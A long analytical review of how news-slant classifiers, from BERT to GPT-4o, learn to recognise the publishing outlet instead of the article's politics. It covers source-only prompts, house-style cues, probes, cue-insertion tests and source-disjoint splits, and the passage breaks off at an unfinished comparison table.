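One likely reason the MLP reached 69% on supposedly unseen outlets is that some of them were not entirely new. *Disentangling Structure and Style* (2023), which uses the same collection, reports merging outlets from one company, such as "CNN" and "CNN (Web News)", to keep them from overlapping between training and test. If the released split treats such variants as separate outlets, a classifier that has learned the label for one will easily classify the other.

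Baly and colleagues designed the media-based split to keep a model from learning to identify an article's source instead of its politics. But GPT-4o scored 88% on the supposedly unseen outlets when the prompt named them.

The split also makes GPT-4o's 88% less precise than it looks. A model given only the source gets the same input for every article from an outlet, so it should give nearly the same answer each time. If the 1,300 articles include about 100 from each outlet, as Baly and colleagues' test set does, GPT-4o's score depends on about a dozen answers, and changing one would move its accuracy by around eight points. The gap between GPT-4o's 88% and Llama 2's 82% could come from a single outlet.

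### Twelve examples in the prompt

Examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy much more when it could also see the source:

| Change from title alone, no examples | AllSides | Ad Fontes | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve examples | +5 points | +5 points | +5 points |
| Source | +24 points | +9 points | 0 |
| Both | +37 points | +18 points | +10 points |

In every dataset, the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, so something about the examples made the source more useful. On AllSides, for instance, the separate gains of 5 and 24 points add up to 29, but the examples and the source together raised accuracy by 37 points, from 50% to 87%.

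For AllSides, the examples probably helped by showing GPT-4o how the dataset's labels work. They came from the training articles, which under a media-based split belong to other outlets, so GPT-4o couldn't copy the label of another article from the same newspaper. But they included bland headlines from partisan outlets with partisan labels, which would counteract the instruction to call bland headlines neutral. Even with all this help, GPT-4o's accuracy was 87%, one point lower than with the outlet's name alone.

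On the other two datasets, GPT-4o may have had an easier way to infer the label, because Haroon and colleagues chose examples that resembled the item being classified. If some came from the same outlet or channel, their labels would have been a strong hint. Few-shot results with a source field would be much easier to interpret if studies reported how often this happened.

Haroon and colleagues describe GPT-4o's combined accuracy of 87% on two news datasets as comparable to human annotation. For AllSides, that comparison means little, because a model can reach the same score without any part of the article.

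### Adding the channel's name to YouTube titles

An average can hide which answers change when the source is given, so Haroon and colleagues drew three new test sets from the YouTube data: 1,000 political videos from news channels, 408 non-political videos from news channels, and 1,000 political videos from other channels, such as those of commentators and influencers. They identified political videos with an existing classifier and news videos with a list of 1,625 news channels. GPT-4o labelled each video twice, first from its title alone and then from the title and channel name.

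The percentages below show how many videos with each label GPT-4o got right, before and after:

| Label | Political news | Non-political news | Political, not news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 54% → 70% | 34% → 58% | 49% → 62% |
| Neutral | 76% → 74% | 92% → 83% | 83% → 83% |
| Conservative | 67% → 74% | 68% → 88% | 49% → 53% |

The outlet's name had its largest effect on non-political news, where titles had the least political content. GPT-4o labelled "The yule log Christmas tradition" neutral, then changed its answer to conservative when given the name Fox News. A yule log isn't conservative in the sense that most users of a slant classifier would care about. But the dataset's labels come from audiences, so the name could raise accuracy on liberal and conservative videos by 20 points or more without giving GPT-4o any information about their content.

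Adding the channel's name to the title lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on neutral non-political videos from 92% to 83%. Most of the new mistakes were liberal labels, which rose from 5% of these videos to 14%. An audit that used these labels to measure how much partisan material a platform recommends would count the mislabelled videos as partisan.

Knowing the channel's name can also correct a misreading. The title "Trump Supporter: Too Much Diversity Will Kill America" looks conservative, and GPT-4o labelled it that way. The video comes from The Young Turks, a left-wing channel that was presumably quoting the supporter to criticise him. When given the channel's name, GPT-4o changed its label to liberal. A person would use the name in the same way, so it would be strange to call this cheating.

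Haroon and colleagues report little movement among the non-news videos and take this as a sign that GPT-4o didn't recognise their channels. Their numbers support this only weakly. When each row is weighted by its number of videos, overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 69% on non-news videos, compared with 67% to 73% on political news. Accuracy on liberal non-news videos rose by 13 points. Several channels in their examples are famous, including Ben Shapiro's, TED-Ed and CGP Grey. GPT-4o labelled CGP Grey's "The Trouble with the Electoral College" liberal from the title and neutral once it had the channel's name. Sorting channels by number of subscribers instead of by whether they carry news would test their explanation better.

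### Items that disagree with their outlet

Haroon and colleagues also selected test items whose labels differed from their outlet's classification as liberal or conservative on AllSides' media bias chart. They gave GPT-4o the title, the source, or both.

| Items | Dataset | Reported number | Title | Source | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not liberal, from liberal outlets | YouTube | 40 | 63% | 47% | 66% |
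| | Ad Fontes | 38 | 58% | 38% | 70% |
| | AllSides | 98 | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Not conservative, from conservative outlets | YouTube | 21 | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| | Ad Fontes | 11 | 57% | 0% | 52% |
| | AllSides | 0 | – | – | – |

Some of the reported percentages don't match the reported item counts. No result on 11 items gives 57%, since six correct answers is 55% and seven is 64%, but 12 out of 21 does. Similarly, 45% is impossible with 21 items but matches five out of 11. In the rows for liberal outlets, 66% is impossible with 40 items but matches 25 out of 38. Unless the percentages are averages over several runs, the counts for YouTube and Ad Fontes were probably swapped, and YouTube had 38 and 11 conflict cases, not 40 and 21.

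The 0% scores from the source alone are close to what the definition of a conflict case guarantees. The result with both inputs is more informative. On YouTube, GPT-4o classified 45% of the conflict-case videos correctly from the title alone but none when it also had the channel's name, so the name overrode the evidence in the title.

If there were only 11 such videos, five correct answers became wrong and no wrong answers became correct. If the name were as likely to fix an answer as to spoil one, five changes would all go in the same direction about once in 16 times by chance. The result is suggestive and fits with the yule log and GPT-4o's added mistakes on neutral videos, but it is too weak to support quoting the 0% as a measured rate.

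On Ad Fontes, the name lowered accuracy on the equivalent items only slightly, from 57% to 52%. On items from liberal outlets, adding the name to the title raised accuracy by 3 points on YouTube and 12 on Ad Fontes. If GPT-4o had treated all these outlets as liberal, the name alone would have scored 0%, as it did for conservative outlets. But the liberal outlets include the Associated Press, ABC News and CBS News, which many people consider neutral. GPT-4o probably treated them as neutral too, so their names led it towards the right answer. An item can therefore be a conflict case by AllSides' rating of the outlet but not by GPT-4o's.

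### The 100% on AllSides

Given only the outlet's name, GPT-4o classified all 98 articles in the AllSides row correctly. A model with only that information should do badly on them, because Haroon and colleagues selected articles whose labels did not match the outlet's rating on the chart. They attribute the result to a high correlation between source and label in the test set, which is surely part of the explanation but can't be all of it.

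Both things can be true if the outlet's rating changed. The collection dates from 2020 or earlier, and Haroon and colleagues compared it with a later chart. Suppose AllSides rated an outlet Center when Baly and colleagues collected the data, then moved it to Lean Left. All its articles would have neutral labels in the dataset, but would look like neutral articles from a liberal outlet when checked against the newer chart. A model that associated the outlet's name with the neutral label would classify them all correctly from the name.

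This is an inference, but the numbers fit it well. Each outlet in Baly and colleagues' test set contributes 100 articles, so the 98 supposed conflict cases are about as many as one outlet would supply. None come from conservative outlets, as one would expect if the labels came almost entirely from outlet ratings. Listing the outlets behind the 98 articles, with their AllSides ratings in 2020, would settle the question quickly.

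If the explanation is right, these articles don't conflict with their outlet in a way that matters for the test, so the AllSides part of the experiment can't show what GPT-4o does when an article's slant differs from its publisher's.

### What an ablation can prove

High source-only accuracy shows that a classifier could do well on that dataset using only the outlet's name, but not that a classifier given the whole article takes this shortcut. If a model scores 88% from the source alone and 88% from the source and title together on the same articles, it might be ignoring the titles. It might also be using them, correcting some of its source-only answers and making an equal number of others wrong.

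Removing the source has a similar limit. GPT-4o's 50% accuracy on AllSides titles measures how well it classifies them without an outlet name, not how much weight it gives the name when it has one. Cues in the text may also still reveal the outlet.

A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. When Haroon and colleagues added video thumbnails to GPT-4o's prompt, its accuracy on YouTube dropped from 64% to 35%, close to guessing. Adding thumbnails took no information away, so they must have disrupted how the model handled the title. Any other added input, including a source field, could have a similar effect.

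Comparing answers item by item gives better evidence of the name's effect. The channel-name experiment added only the channel's name to each title, so when many answers moved towards the channel's leaning, the name was very likely the cause. A name-swap test extends this by giving the same article several different names. Neither comparison shows that a changed answer was a mistake, as the Young Turks video illustrates.

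When an article's slant differs from its outlet's, a classifier that labels it correctly from the text but incorrectly once it also has the outlet's name is taking the shortcut, at least on that article. Testing for this requires article-level labels and far more than 11 videos. At the 3% rate of disagreement in the AllSides collection, researchers would have to label about 10,000 articles to find 300 such cases, unless they deliberately searched for them among, say, guest columns and wire reports.

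## Traces of the outlet in the article text

A classifier that receives no source field, URL or masthead can still often recognise the outlet from traces in the text. If almost every Politico article in a training set has the label "left", a phrase that appears mainly in Politico can predict "left" as reliably as a politically loaded phrase would.

### Words that give an outlet away

In *Identifying Partisan Slant in News Articles and Twitter during Political Crises* (2016), Karamshuk, Lokot and colleagues called these traces "news source markers". They studied Russian-language coverage of the 2013–14 protests in Ukraine and the conflict that followed. Their classifier sorted articles into Ukrainian, Russian pro-government and Russian independent, and each article took the label of its news agency. Each label covered only five agencies, so the classifier could have scored well by learning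 the habits of those 15 agencies.

To find the markers, they first measured how often a word w appears at an outlet s:

ρ(w, s) = (articles from s that contain w) / (all articles from s).

They then divided this by the sum of the word's frequencies at every outlet:

R(w, s) = ρ(w, s) / Σₜ ρ(w, t).

The ratio is 1 if only one outlet uses the word, and 1/15 if 15 outlets use it equally often. A word that appears in only one story can also have a ratio of 1, so a marker isn't much use to a classifier unless ρ is also high.

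Some markers were names. The letter "Ъ", the newspaper Kommersant's abbreviation of its name, appeared in 38% of its articles and had a ratio of 1. But *gospodin*, roughly the Russian for "Mr", appeared in 29% of Kommersant's articles and had a ratio of 0.79, so its frequencies at all the other outlets add up to only about 8 percentage points (0.29 / 0.79 − 0.29 = 0.077). Deleting the newspaper's name would leave this marker in place. Karamshuk and colleagues found that deleting the most prominent markers didn't work well either, and changed the training procedure instead.

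### Naming the outlet from cleaned text

After removing author and outlet names from their AllSides articles, Baly and colleagues trained BERT to identify which of the 73 outlets had published each article from the remaining text. It was right for 80.12% of the test articles, while always guessing the outlet with the most articles would have been right for 10.21%. Its macro-F1, which gives every outlet equal weight, was lower at 59.72%, so the model probably did worse on outlets that contributed few articles.

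BERT may have used house style, but newspapers also differ in the subjects they cover and in their political vocabulary. D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-Learning media bias*, used differences in political vocabulary to measure slant. They collected articles from about 100 US news sources and ranked phrases by how much information each gives about which newspaper an article came from. Some phrases identify a newspaper but have no political meaning, such as "Squawk Box", the name of a CNBC programme. To exclude such clues, D'Alonzo and Tegmark converted British spellings to American ones and discarded any phrase with more than 90% of its occurrences in one newspaper. They then screened the remaining candidates by hand.

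Many of the surviving phrases were political. In articles about Black Lives Matter, the right-wing site PJ Media used "riots" 0.97 times per article and the New York Times 0.02 times. D'Alonzo and Tegmark arranged the newspapers by their use of such phrases, without giving the method any slant labels, and one axis closely matched outside ratings of left and right. For a classifier, the word "riots" is therefore both a clue to the outlet and fair evidence of the article's slant.

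The 80.12% shows that BERT can recognise outlets easily, but it doesn't measure the size of the shortcut, because part of what BERT recognises may be slant. The concern is the rest, which *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) describes as "non-slant text features predictive of outlet identity" when checking its own RoBERTa-based measure. Separating the two requires looking at the actual sentences.

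### Extracting the cues

Chun and colleagues trained a network to name the outlet that published each article in the AllSides collection. After discarding duplicates and articles that were too long or too short, they had 27,327 articles. They used only the 24 outlets with at least 100 articles each, and the network reached 84% accuracy. This isn't directly comparable with BERT's 80.12%, since choosing among 24 outlets is easier than choosing among 73.

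The network was a hierarchical attention network (HAN), which combines word vectors into a vector for each sentence and then combines the sentence vectors into one for the article. That structure made it possible to ask how much each sentence contributed to the network's choice of outlet. If eᵢ is the vector for sentence i and f is the network's score for the outlet, the sentence's contribution is

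aᵢ = Σₖ (∂f / ∂eᵢₖ) × eᵢₖ,

where k runs over the numbers in the vector. The gradient ∂f/∂eᵢₖ measures how quickly the score changes when one of those numbers changes. Multiplying it by the number itself and adding up the results gives a rough estimate of how much the score would fall if the whole vector were replaced by zeros.

Chun and colleagues deleted the sentence with the highest value from the article and ran the network again. They repeated this until the network gave the outlet a probability below 10%. Repetition matters because articles often contain several cues. If a newsletter notice is enough to identify Politico, the network may give little weight to Politico's house style until the notice is gone.

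A sentence found this way might be peculiar to one article, for instance because it names a person whom only that outlet interviewed. Chun and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that recur. For each outlet, they compressed the sentence vectors to fewer dimensions with a method called UMAP and grouped nearby ones with a clustering method called HDBSCAN. This produced an average of 17.6 clusters per outlet, which they sorted into three types:

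| Type of cue | What recurs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | The exact wording | "You can unsubscribe at any time." (Politico); a newsletter sign-up notice (New York Times) |
| Template | A fixed form with changing details | "Update at" followed by a time (NPR); a city name such as "WASHINGTON" at the start (USA Today) |
| Part of a sentence | House style | Double dashes (Fox News); capitalised prepositions such as "On" and "To" (NPR); "Mr." (New York Times and Washington Times) |

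None of these examples relates to politics. Some cues included the outlet's name, such as "View all New York Times letters." Baly and colleagues' cleaning should have removed that name, so either it missed some cases or Chun and colleagues used the original text that comes with the collection.

"Mr." is an unusual case because the two newspapers that favour it lean in opposite directions, the New York Times to the left and the Washington Times to the right. On its own, it helps a classifier narrow down the outlet but not the slant. With a second cue that tells the two newspapers apart, the classifier can identify the outlet and predict that outlet's label. A style habit can therefore contribute to the shortcut even if it has no overall correlation with left or right.

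Templates at the start of an article are especially easy for a classifier to use. *Southern Newswires* (2025) describes BERT classifiers that recognise three American news agencies in newspapers from 1960 to 1975. The classifiers received only the headline, the byline and the first 100 characters of each article, yet their F1 scores ranged from 0.988 to almost 1. Many of these snippets probably contained the agency's credit, which would have made the task easy. BERT's limit of 512 tokens also favours cues near the beginning, because a newsletter notice at the foot of a long article is cut off.

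### Why deleting the cues is not enough

Whole sentences and templates are easy to remove once found, but Chun and colleagues say earlier work on slant hadn't removed them. They consider it impossible to remove every style cue.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular fake-news collection in which all the real articles come from Reuters and the fake ones come from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore tell the two apart by recognising Reuters. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so it looks like the most obvious cue.

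Removing the agency's name and the opening dateline lowered the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier only from 0.994 to 0.989. Removing duplicate articles as well lowered it to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 single words the classifier relied on most, and the classifier still scored 0.926. The deleted words included "said" and the days of the week, which are common in agency reports, and "video" and "getty", which appear in captions and image credits on web pages.

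Some of what remained was surely subject matter and tone, since the fake articles differed from Reuters reports in more than house style. The task is also easier than slant classification, where each label covers several outlets. Still, the result fits what Karamshuk and colleagues found when they deleted markers. A publisher's habits show up in so many ordinary words that removing the most obvious ones leaves plenty for a classifier to use.

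### Recovering the outlet from a slant classifier

So far, the networks that named outlets had been trained to do so. Chun and colleagues next tested whether a network trained only on slant also picks up the outlet. They used six models of kinds common in earlier slant research:

- HLSTM and HAN, which build an article's vector from its words and sentences;
- two models, called GNN and Transformer after the networks they use, which combine sentence vectors supplied by RoBERTa;
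- BERT and RoBERTa themselves, which take in only the first 512 tokens.

Researchers trained each model to predict slant, then froze it and replaced its final layer with a new one, called a probe. They trained only the probe, teaching it to name the outlet. On a random split, the models had predicted slant with 78% to 87% accuracy. The probes named the right outlet for between 54% (HLSTM) and 78% (RoBERTa) of the articles.

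Because the labels follow the outlets, knowing an article's slant helps predict its outlet, but this can't account for the 54% result. The largest outlet supplies about 10% of the AllSides collection, so a probe that used only the slant and always predicted the largest outlet with that slant would be right at most about 31% of the time. Chun and colleagues' filtering of the articles could have raised that limit, but not to 54%. The frozen models must contain information about the outlet beyond its slant.

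The probe doesn't establish Chun and colleagues' conclusion that the models use information about the outlet to predict slant. A frozen model produces a vector h for each article. The original final layer calculates its three slant scores as Wh + b, and the probe calculates its outlet scores from the same vector as Vh + c, where W, b, V and c are learned in training. V can give weight to patterns in h that W doesn't, so the probe could identify the outlet perfectly from patterns that don't affect the slant scores.

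The outlet information may not come from the slant training either. BERT and RoBERTa had already learned a lot about English before that training, which may have been enough to distinguish a newspaper that writes "Mr." from one that doesn't. In the GNN and Transformer models, the RoBERTa that supplied the sentence vectors was frozen during slant training. The most useful control would be to train the same probe on each network before slant training. If the probe's accuracy on RoBERTa rose from 75% before slant training to 78% after, the training would have added almost no outlet information. If it rose from 40% to 78%, training on copied labels would have taught the network to distinguish outlets. Chun and colleagues' paper doesn't include this comparison. Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, that probes can extract significant information even from random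 features, so an accuracy figure needs a baseline.

Belinkov also describes control datasets, in which the property of interest does not help with the main task. For slant, the training set would contain equal numbers of articles labelled left, centre and right from each outlet. If a probe could predict the outlet just as well from a model trained on this set, the 54% to 78% would be weak evidence of the shortcut.

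A different control tests whether the probe has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. One probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random ones. The difference, which they call selectivity, was 4.5 points, so most of its accuracy on the real ones could have come from memorising words. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% on the real ones and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, still describes selectivity as a check on probes.

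Memorisation is a smaller worry for Chun and colleagues' probes because they were linear and a whole article, unlike a word, does not normally appear in both the training and test data. A control with random outlet labels would be easy to pass, since a probe trained on them would do no better than guessing on new articles. Passing it wouldn't show whether the slant scores depend on the outlet.

Testing for dependence requires changing the outlet information and seeing whether the slant prediction changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by erasing a property from a model's internal vectors and comparing the effect on its output with the effect of removing random information. To apply this method to slant, a researcher would erase the information that lets a probe identify the outlet and count how many slant predictions change. The result would need careful interpretation, because erasing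 everything that distinguishes PJ Media from the New York Times would also erase PJ Media's frequent use of the word "riots".

### Inserting a cue from another outlet

Chun and colleagues changed the article rather than the vector, placing one sentence from another outlet at the beginning and checking whether the predicted slant changed. If adding a line about unsubscribing changes the prediction from right-leaning to left-leaning, the model has relied on something other than the article's politics.

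The sentences came from the three largest outlets for each label, nine in all. Chun and colleagues sampled 252 whole-sentence and template cues and 1,682 style cues from the larger clusters, and tried each on 500 test articles. The flip rate is the share of articles whose predicted slant changed. The table compares it with the outlet accuracy from the probe. Chun and colleagues report the average flip rates for BERT, RoBERTa and GNN. The other three rates are averages of their results by outlet and cue type.

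| Model | Outlet accuracy from the probe | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73% | 62% |
| RoBERTa | 78% | 57% |
| GNN | 55% | 53% |
| HLSTM | 54% | 44% |
| HAN | 60% | 35% |
| Transformer | 64% | 29% |

Chun and colleagues report nearly 37% for the hierarchical models, in which they include GNN. This figure matches only the average of the last three rows.

Models with higher values in one column don't consistently have higher values in the other. The probe recovered the outlet better from the Transformer than from the GNN, but inserted cues changed the Transformer's predictions about half as often as the GNN's. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if a model can contain information about the outlet without using much of it.

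Chun and colleagues calculated the flip rates by averaging only the most effective cues, the top 50% of the whole sentences and templates and the top 5% of the style cues, so the rates don't describe a typical sentence. For example, if 190 of an outlet's 200 style cues each changed 5% of predictions and the other ten each changed 80%, the average for all 200 would be 8.75%, but the reported rate would be 80%.

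RoBERTa's rate for the top half of Politico's whole sentences and templates averaged 83%, so the average for the whole group must be at least 41.5%, even if the other half had no effect. These cues therefore had a large effect even without the selection. Where only the top 5% were selected, the full average is guaranteed to be only a twentieth of the reported rate, so RoBERTa's 82% for Politico's style cues guarantees an average of just 4.1%. Some of the figures also rest on very few sentences. Townhall, a conservative website, contributed only three whole-sentence or template cues, so its rate comes from one or two of them.

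A sentence that contains a style cue, such as "Mr." or a double dash, may also be about a political subject, such as taxes or abortion. Chun and colleagues chose the 5% of sentences that changed the most predictions, so they may have picked those with the most political content. A fair comparison would apply the same selection to sentences on similar subjects without the house style.

Newsletter notices avoid this problem because they contain no politics. The results for The Hill, an outlet labelled centre, are evidence that the model isn't just confused by any strange sentence at the start of an article. The Hill's whole sentences and templates changed only 12% of RoBERTa's predictions, while Politico's changed 83%. If strangeness were the cause, the two should have had similar effects. Chun and colleagues think the difference comes from how common the cues are, since one Politico cue appears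 in about 250 articles and one from The Hill in about 50. A model that sees a cue more often has more opportunity to learn its link to a label.

Placing the cue first may have made BERT and RoBERTa look more susceptible than they would be in ordinary use, because their 512-token limit would cut off many notices at the foot of an article but never one at the top. On the other hand, each article kept its own outlet's cues, which would have competed with the inserted one. The flip rates therefore don't show how often these models rely on an article's real cues. Deleting those cues and counting the changed predictions would test this more directly. The results do show that some sentences with no political content can change a model's answer on a large share of articles. Chun and colleagues went on to design a model that avoids such cues.

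### Recognition by current language models

All six models are small compared with current language models, which can also draw on prior knowledge of an outlet if they recognise it from the text. There is good evidence that current models can recognise individual writers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without giving them web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews and their writers' names had never been public, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Having an AI rewrite a text hid its author only partly, because clues in the content remained.

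Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the writer of 92% of stories by people it rated as very familiar, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as not at all familiar.

Desai and colleagues tested these models on reviewers, researchers, fiction writers and Reddit users, but not on newspapers. A large newspaper should be more familiar to a model than almost any peer reviewer, but its many writers make its style less uniform. A model may therefore recognize a well-known outlet even when the prompt omits its name. As with the probes, a model that can name the outlet when asked might not use it when judging slant. Chun and colleagues' insertion test would help show whether it does, but no one appears to have repeated the test on a current language model.

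## Testing on outlets absent from training

A newsletter notice that identifies Politico doesn't help a slant classifier with articles from a newspaper that doesn't use the notice. If the classifier depends on such cues, its accuracy should fall on articles from outlets absent from its training data. Researchers check this by comparing accuracy on the usual random split with accuracy on a source-disjoint split, in which no outlet appears in both the training and test sets.

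### One test set, two training sets

Baly and colleagues used the same 1,200 articles for both tests, 100 from each of 12 outlets in the AllSides collection, which ruled out the possibility that accuracy fell because one set of test articles was harder. The collection had another 5,470 articles from those outlets. For the source-disjoint split, the researchers left these out and trained and validated only on articles from the other 61 outlets. For the random split, they included them in training and validation, so a classifier could learn the habits of the test outlets beforehand.

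They trained BERT and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time. The LSTM had about 1.1 million adjustable parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million.

| | Random split | Source-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Training articles | 26,828 | 22,969 |
| Outlets in training | 73 | 46 |
| Test outlets also in training | 12 | 0 |
| BERT's accuracy | 79.83% | 36.75% |
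| LSTM's accuracy | 66.17% | 32.30% |

BERT lost 43 points and the LSTM 34. The test articles were the same, so the cause must lie in the training. The random split provided 17% more training articles, but 3,859 extra articles from unrelated outlets are unlikely to have made so large a difference.

A rough calculation suggests that BERT could have reached its random-split score of 79.83% by recognising outlets alone. When Baly and colleagues trained it to name the outlet, it was right for 80% of articles. Giving each article the usual label of the outlet BERT named would then be correct for about 0.80 × 0.969 = 78% of articles, even if every article with a misidentified outlet got the wrong slant. The two experiments used different test articles, so the close match between 78% and 79.83% is partly luck.

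The larger network's performance also fell more on unseen outlets. Baly and colleagues cite a 2019 study of propaganda detection by Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, which similarly found that errors could rise drastically on unseen sources, and that they rose more with more powerful representations of the text. A more capable classifier is better at finding any feature that predicts the label, including the outlet's identity.

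### Scoring below the majority baseline

Both networks did worse on unseen outlets than the majority baseline of 41.67%, even though they were trained on almost 23,000 articles. The baseline gives every article the same label.

The rule has an unfair advantage, though, because whoever calculates it knows which label is most common in the test set. Suppose a classifier's answers have nothing to do with the true labels. If it gives label k to a share qₖ of the articles, and a share pₖ really have that label, its expected accuracy is

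Σₖ qₖ × pₖ.

This is a weighted average of the pₖ, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is the majority baseline. A classifier that guesses each label equally often will get one-third right on average, whatever the mix of labels. BERT's 36.75% is slightly better than such guessing, and the LSTM's 32.30% is slightly worse. Neither model had learned much that worked on new outlets. BERT does beat the majority baseline on macro-F1, 0.355 to 0.196, because it used all three labels.

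A classifier can also do worse than guessing if a cue it learned in training goes with a different label in the test outlets. Suppose the training data include the New York Times but not the Washington Times. The classifier might learn to associate "Mr." with the label "left", then apply that label to the Washington Times, a conservative newspaper that also uses "Mr." Because an outlet's habits appear in most of its articles, the classifier could repeat this mistake on up to 100 test articles, lowering its accuracy by as much as 8.3 percentage points. BERT classified only 59 fewer articles correctly than the majority baseline.

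A classifier can score poorly on unseen outlets for reasons other than reliance on outlet identity. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) tests classifiers that separate propaganda from mainstream news, mostly about the Russia–Ukraine conflict. A text-only version had an accuracy of 79.45% on a random split and 20.54% on unseen sources, where its F1 score for propaganda was zero. The two accuracies add up to 99.99%, so the classifier had apparently labeled every article propaganda on the random split and every article mainstream on the unseen sources. If so, it had learned nothing useful, and the 59-point drop isn't evidence that it relied on the source.

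### Unreliable news and shuffled labels

Baly and colleagues used only one set of test outlets and trained each network once. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) studied the related task of detecting unreliable news and repeated the source-disjoint split five times with different sites. They took articles from NELA, a large collection gathered directly from news sites, and labelled each one with its site's reliability rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. An accurate Daily Mail report on a politician suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen was therefore labelled unreliable, although it closely resembled reports on sites with high ratings.

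They balanced the two labels, so random guessing would be right half the time. They tested RoBERTa and logistic regression, a simple method that here adds up a weight for each word in the title. The table gives accuracy, with the standard deviation across the five source-disjoint splits in brackets.

| Classifier and input | Random split | Unseen sites | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
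| Logistic regression, title | 77.45% | 67.18% (4.13) | 66.29% |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.22% | 70.40% (4.28) | 74.37% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.94% | 80.36% (11.91) | 95.04% |

When given the title and article, RoBERTa scored 16.6 points lower on unseen sites. It still did much better than guessing, so it had learned something that applied to other sites. But its accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which sites were in the test.

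The last column comes from a test of memorisation. Zhou and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels among the sites, gave every article its site's new label, and trained the classifiers on a random split as before. Some sites kept their old label by chance, but the labels no longer had any connection with reliability. A classifier could do well only by recognising an article's site and having memorised that site's label.

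RoBERTa's accuracy was 95.04%, 1.9 points lower than with the real labels. A classifier can therefore score highly on this kind of test without learning anything about reliability.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the classifiers memorise sites instead of doing the real task. The test with shuffled labels proves only that RoBERTa can memorise sites when it has no alternative. With real labels, it might have used signs of unreliable reporting, at least for some articles. The large fall on unseen sites makes memorisation the better explanation for much of its score. The evidence is weaker for RoBERTa with titles alone, where shuffling the labels lowered the score by 10.9 points. A title contains less information about the site, so features that unreliable sites share were more useful to the classifier.

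The same test would work for slant. It requires no new annotation, only a dataset in which the outlets' names are known.

### New sites that resemble old ones

Zhou and colleagues suspected that their results varied so much because some new sites closely resemble sites in the training data. For each test site with at least 100 articles, they calculated

similarity score = (distance to the nearest training site with the opposite label) / (distance to the nearest training site with the same label).

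A score above 1 means the site's closest match in the training data has the right label. Distances were calculated from RoBERTa's article vectors. With Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the ten sites that RoBERTa classified most accurately had an average score of 11.59, and the ten it classified least accurately averaged 5.79. Three other distance measures gave the same ordering.

The explanation is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. The vectors came from the classifier, and training a classifier tends to move the vectors of articles with the same predicted label closer together. A site that RoBERTa classifies correctly will therefore usually be near training sites with the same label, whether or not the sites were alike to begin with. Vectors from a network not trained on reliability would give a fairer comparison.

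A source-disjoint split can leave shortcuts in place when test outlets resemble training outlets. Two sites with the same owner may share a template or a newsletter notice, and a classifier that learns this cue from one site can use it on the other.

Outlets also mention each other. Aksenov and colleagues kept the publishers in their German test set out of training, then looked at which words received the most attention from BERT in far-left and far-right articles. One was "Tichys", from the magazine name Tichys Einblick. They found that many other publishers, most of them labelled far-right, refer to the magazine, so its name could help a classifier even with a publisher absent from its training data. They acknowledge that high attention to a word doesn't prove that the word affected the classification.

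### Other reasons for the fall

Besides having different habits, new outlets may cover other subjects or express the same politics in a different vocabulary. Even a classifier that had never relied on outlet identity would therefore lose some accuracy on them, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much a classifier relies on the shortcut.

Verma's fake-news experiments give some idea of how much a change of subject can affect a classifier's performance. All the real articles came from Reuters, but the training articles were about US politics and the test articles were world news. The fake articles used for training and testing also came from different subject categories. A simple word-based classifier's F1 score fell from 0.991 to 0.807.

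Most of that fall occurred because the test set had a different proportion of fake articles, so the classifier's cut-off for calling an article fake no longer suited the data. When Verma resampled the real articles to restore the original proportion, F1 rose to 0.943. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones without using a cut-off, fell by 5.2 points. That is a better estimate of how much the change of subject hurt performance. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, lost 12.9 points on the same measure, although it had done better than the simple classifier on familiar subjects.

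The time between training and test articles seems to matter less than the outlet. Several outlets often report the same event, so a classifier could in principle learn to recognize the event instead of the outlet. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on articles from 2018, tested it on each month of 2019, and found no clear decline in performance as the gap grew. They also found that words from sports coverage were common in the titles RoBERTa classified correctly, while words from political coverage were common in the titles it misclassified. This is discouraging for slant classification, where nearly all the articles are political.

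Copied labels probably account for part of the fall in Baly and colleagues' experiment. BERT scored 79.83% on the random split, well above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 48% on AllSides articles and GPT-4o's 62% when Wang and colleagues withheld the outlet's name. BERT is very unlikely to have been better at recognizing political slant, so much of its lead must come from having learned which labels go with which outlets. On new outlets it lost that advantage and did poorly with only the text to go on. Changes to the training can recover some of the loss.

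If copied labels encourage the shortcut, accuracy should fall less when the labels come from another source. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* provides a 2026 test, using a RoBERTa model trained to predict whether a Democratic or a Republican politician had shared an article on Twitter. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for the two parties, was 83.1% on outlets included in training and 76.9% on unseen outlets.

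The raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare because random guessing is right half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. The last column below therefore shows each drop divided by the classifier's original margin over guessing.

| Study | Source of the labels | Same outlets | New outlets | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
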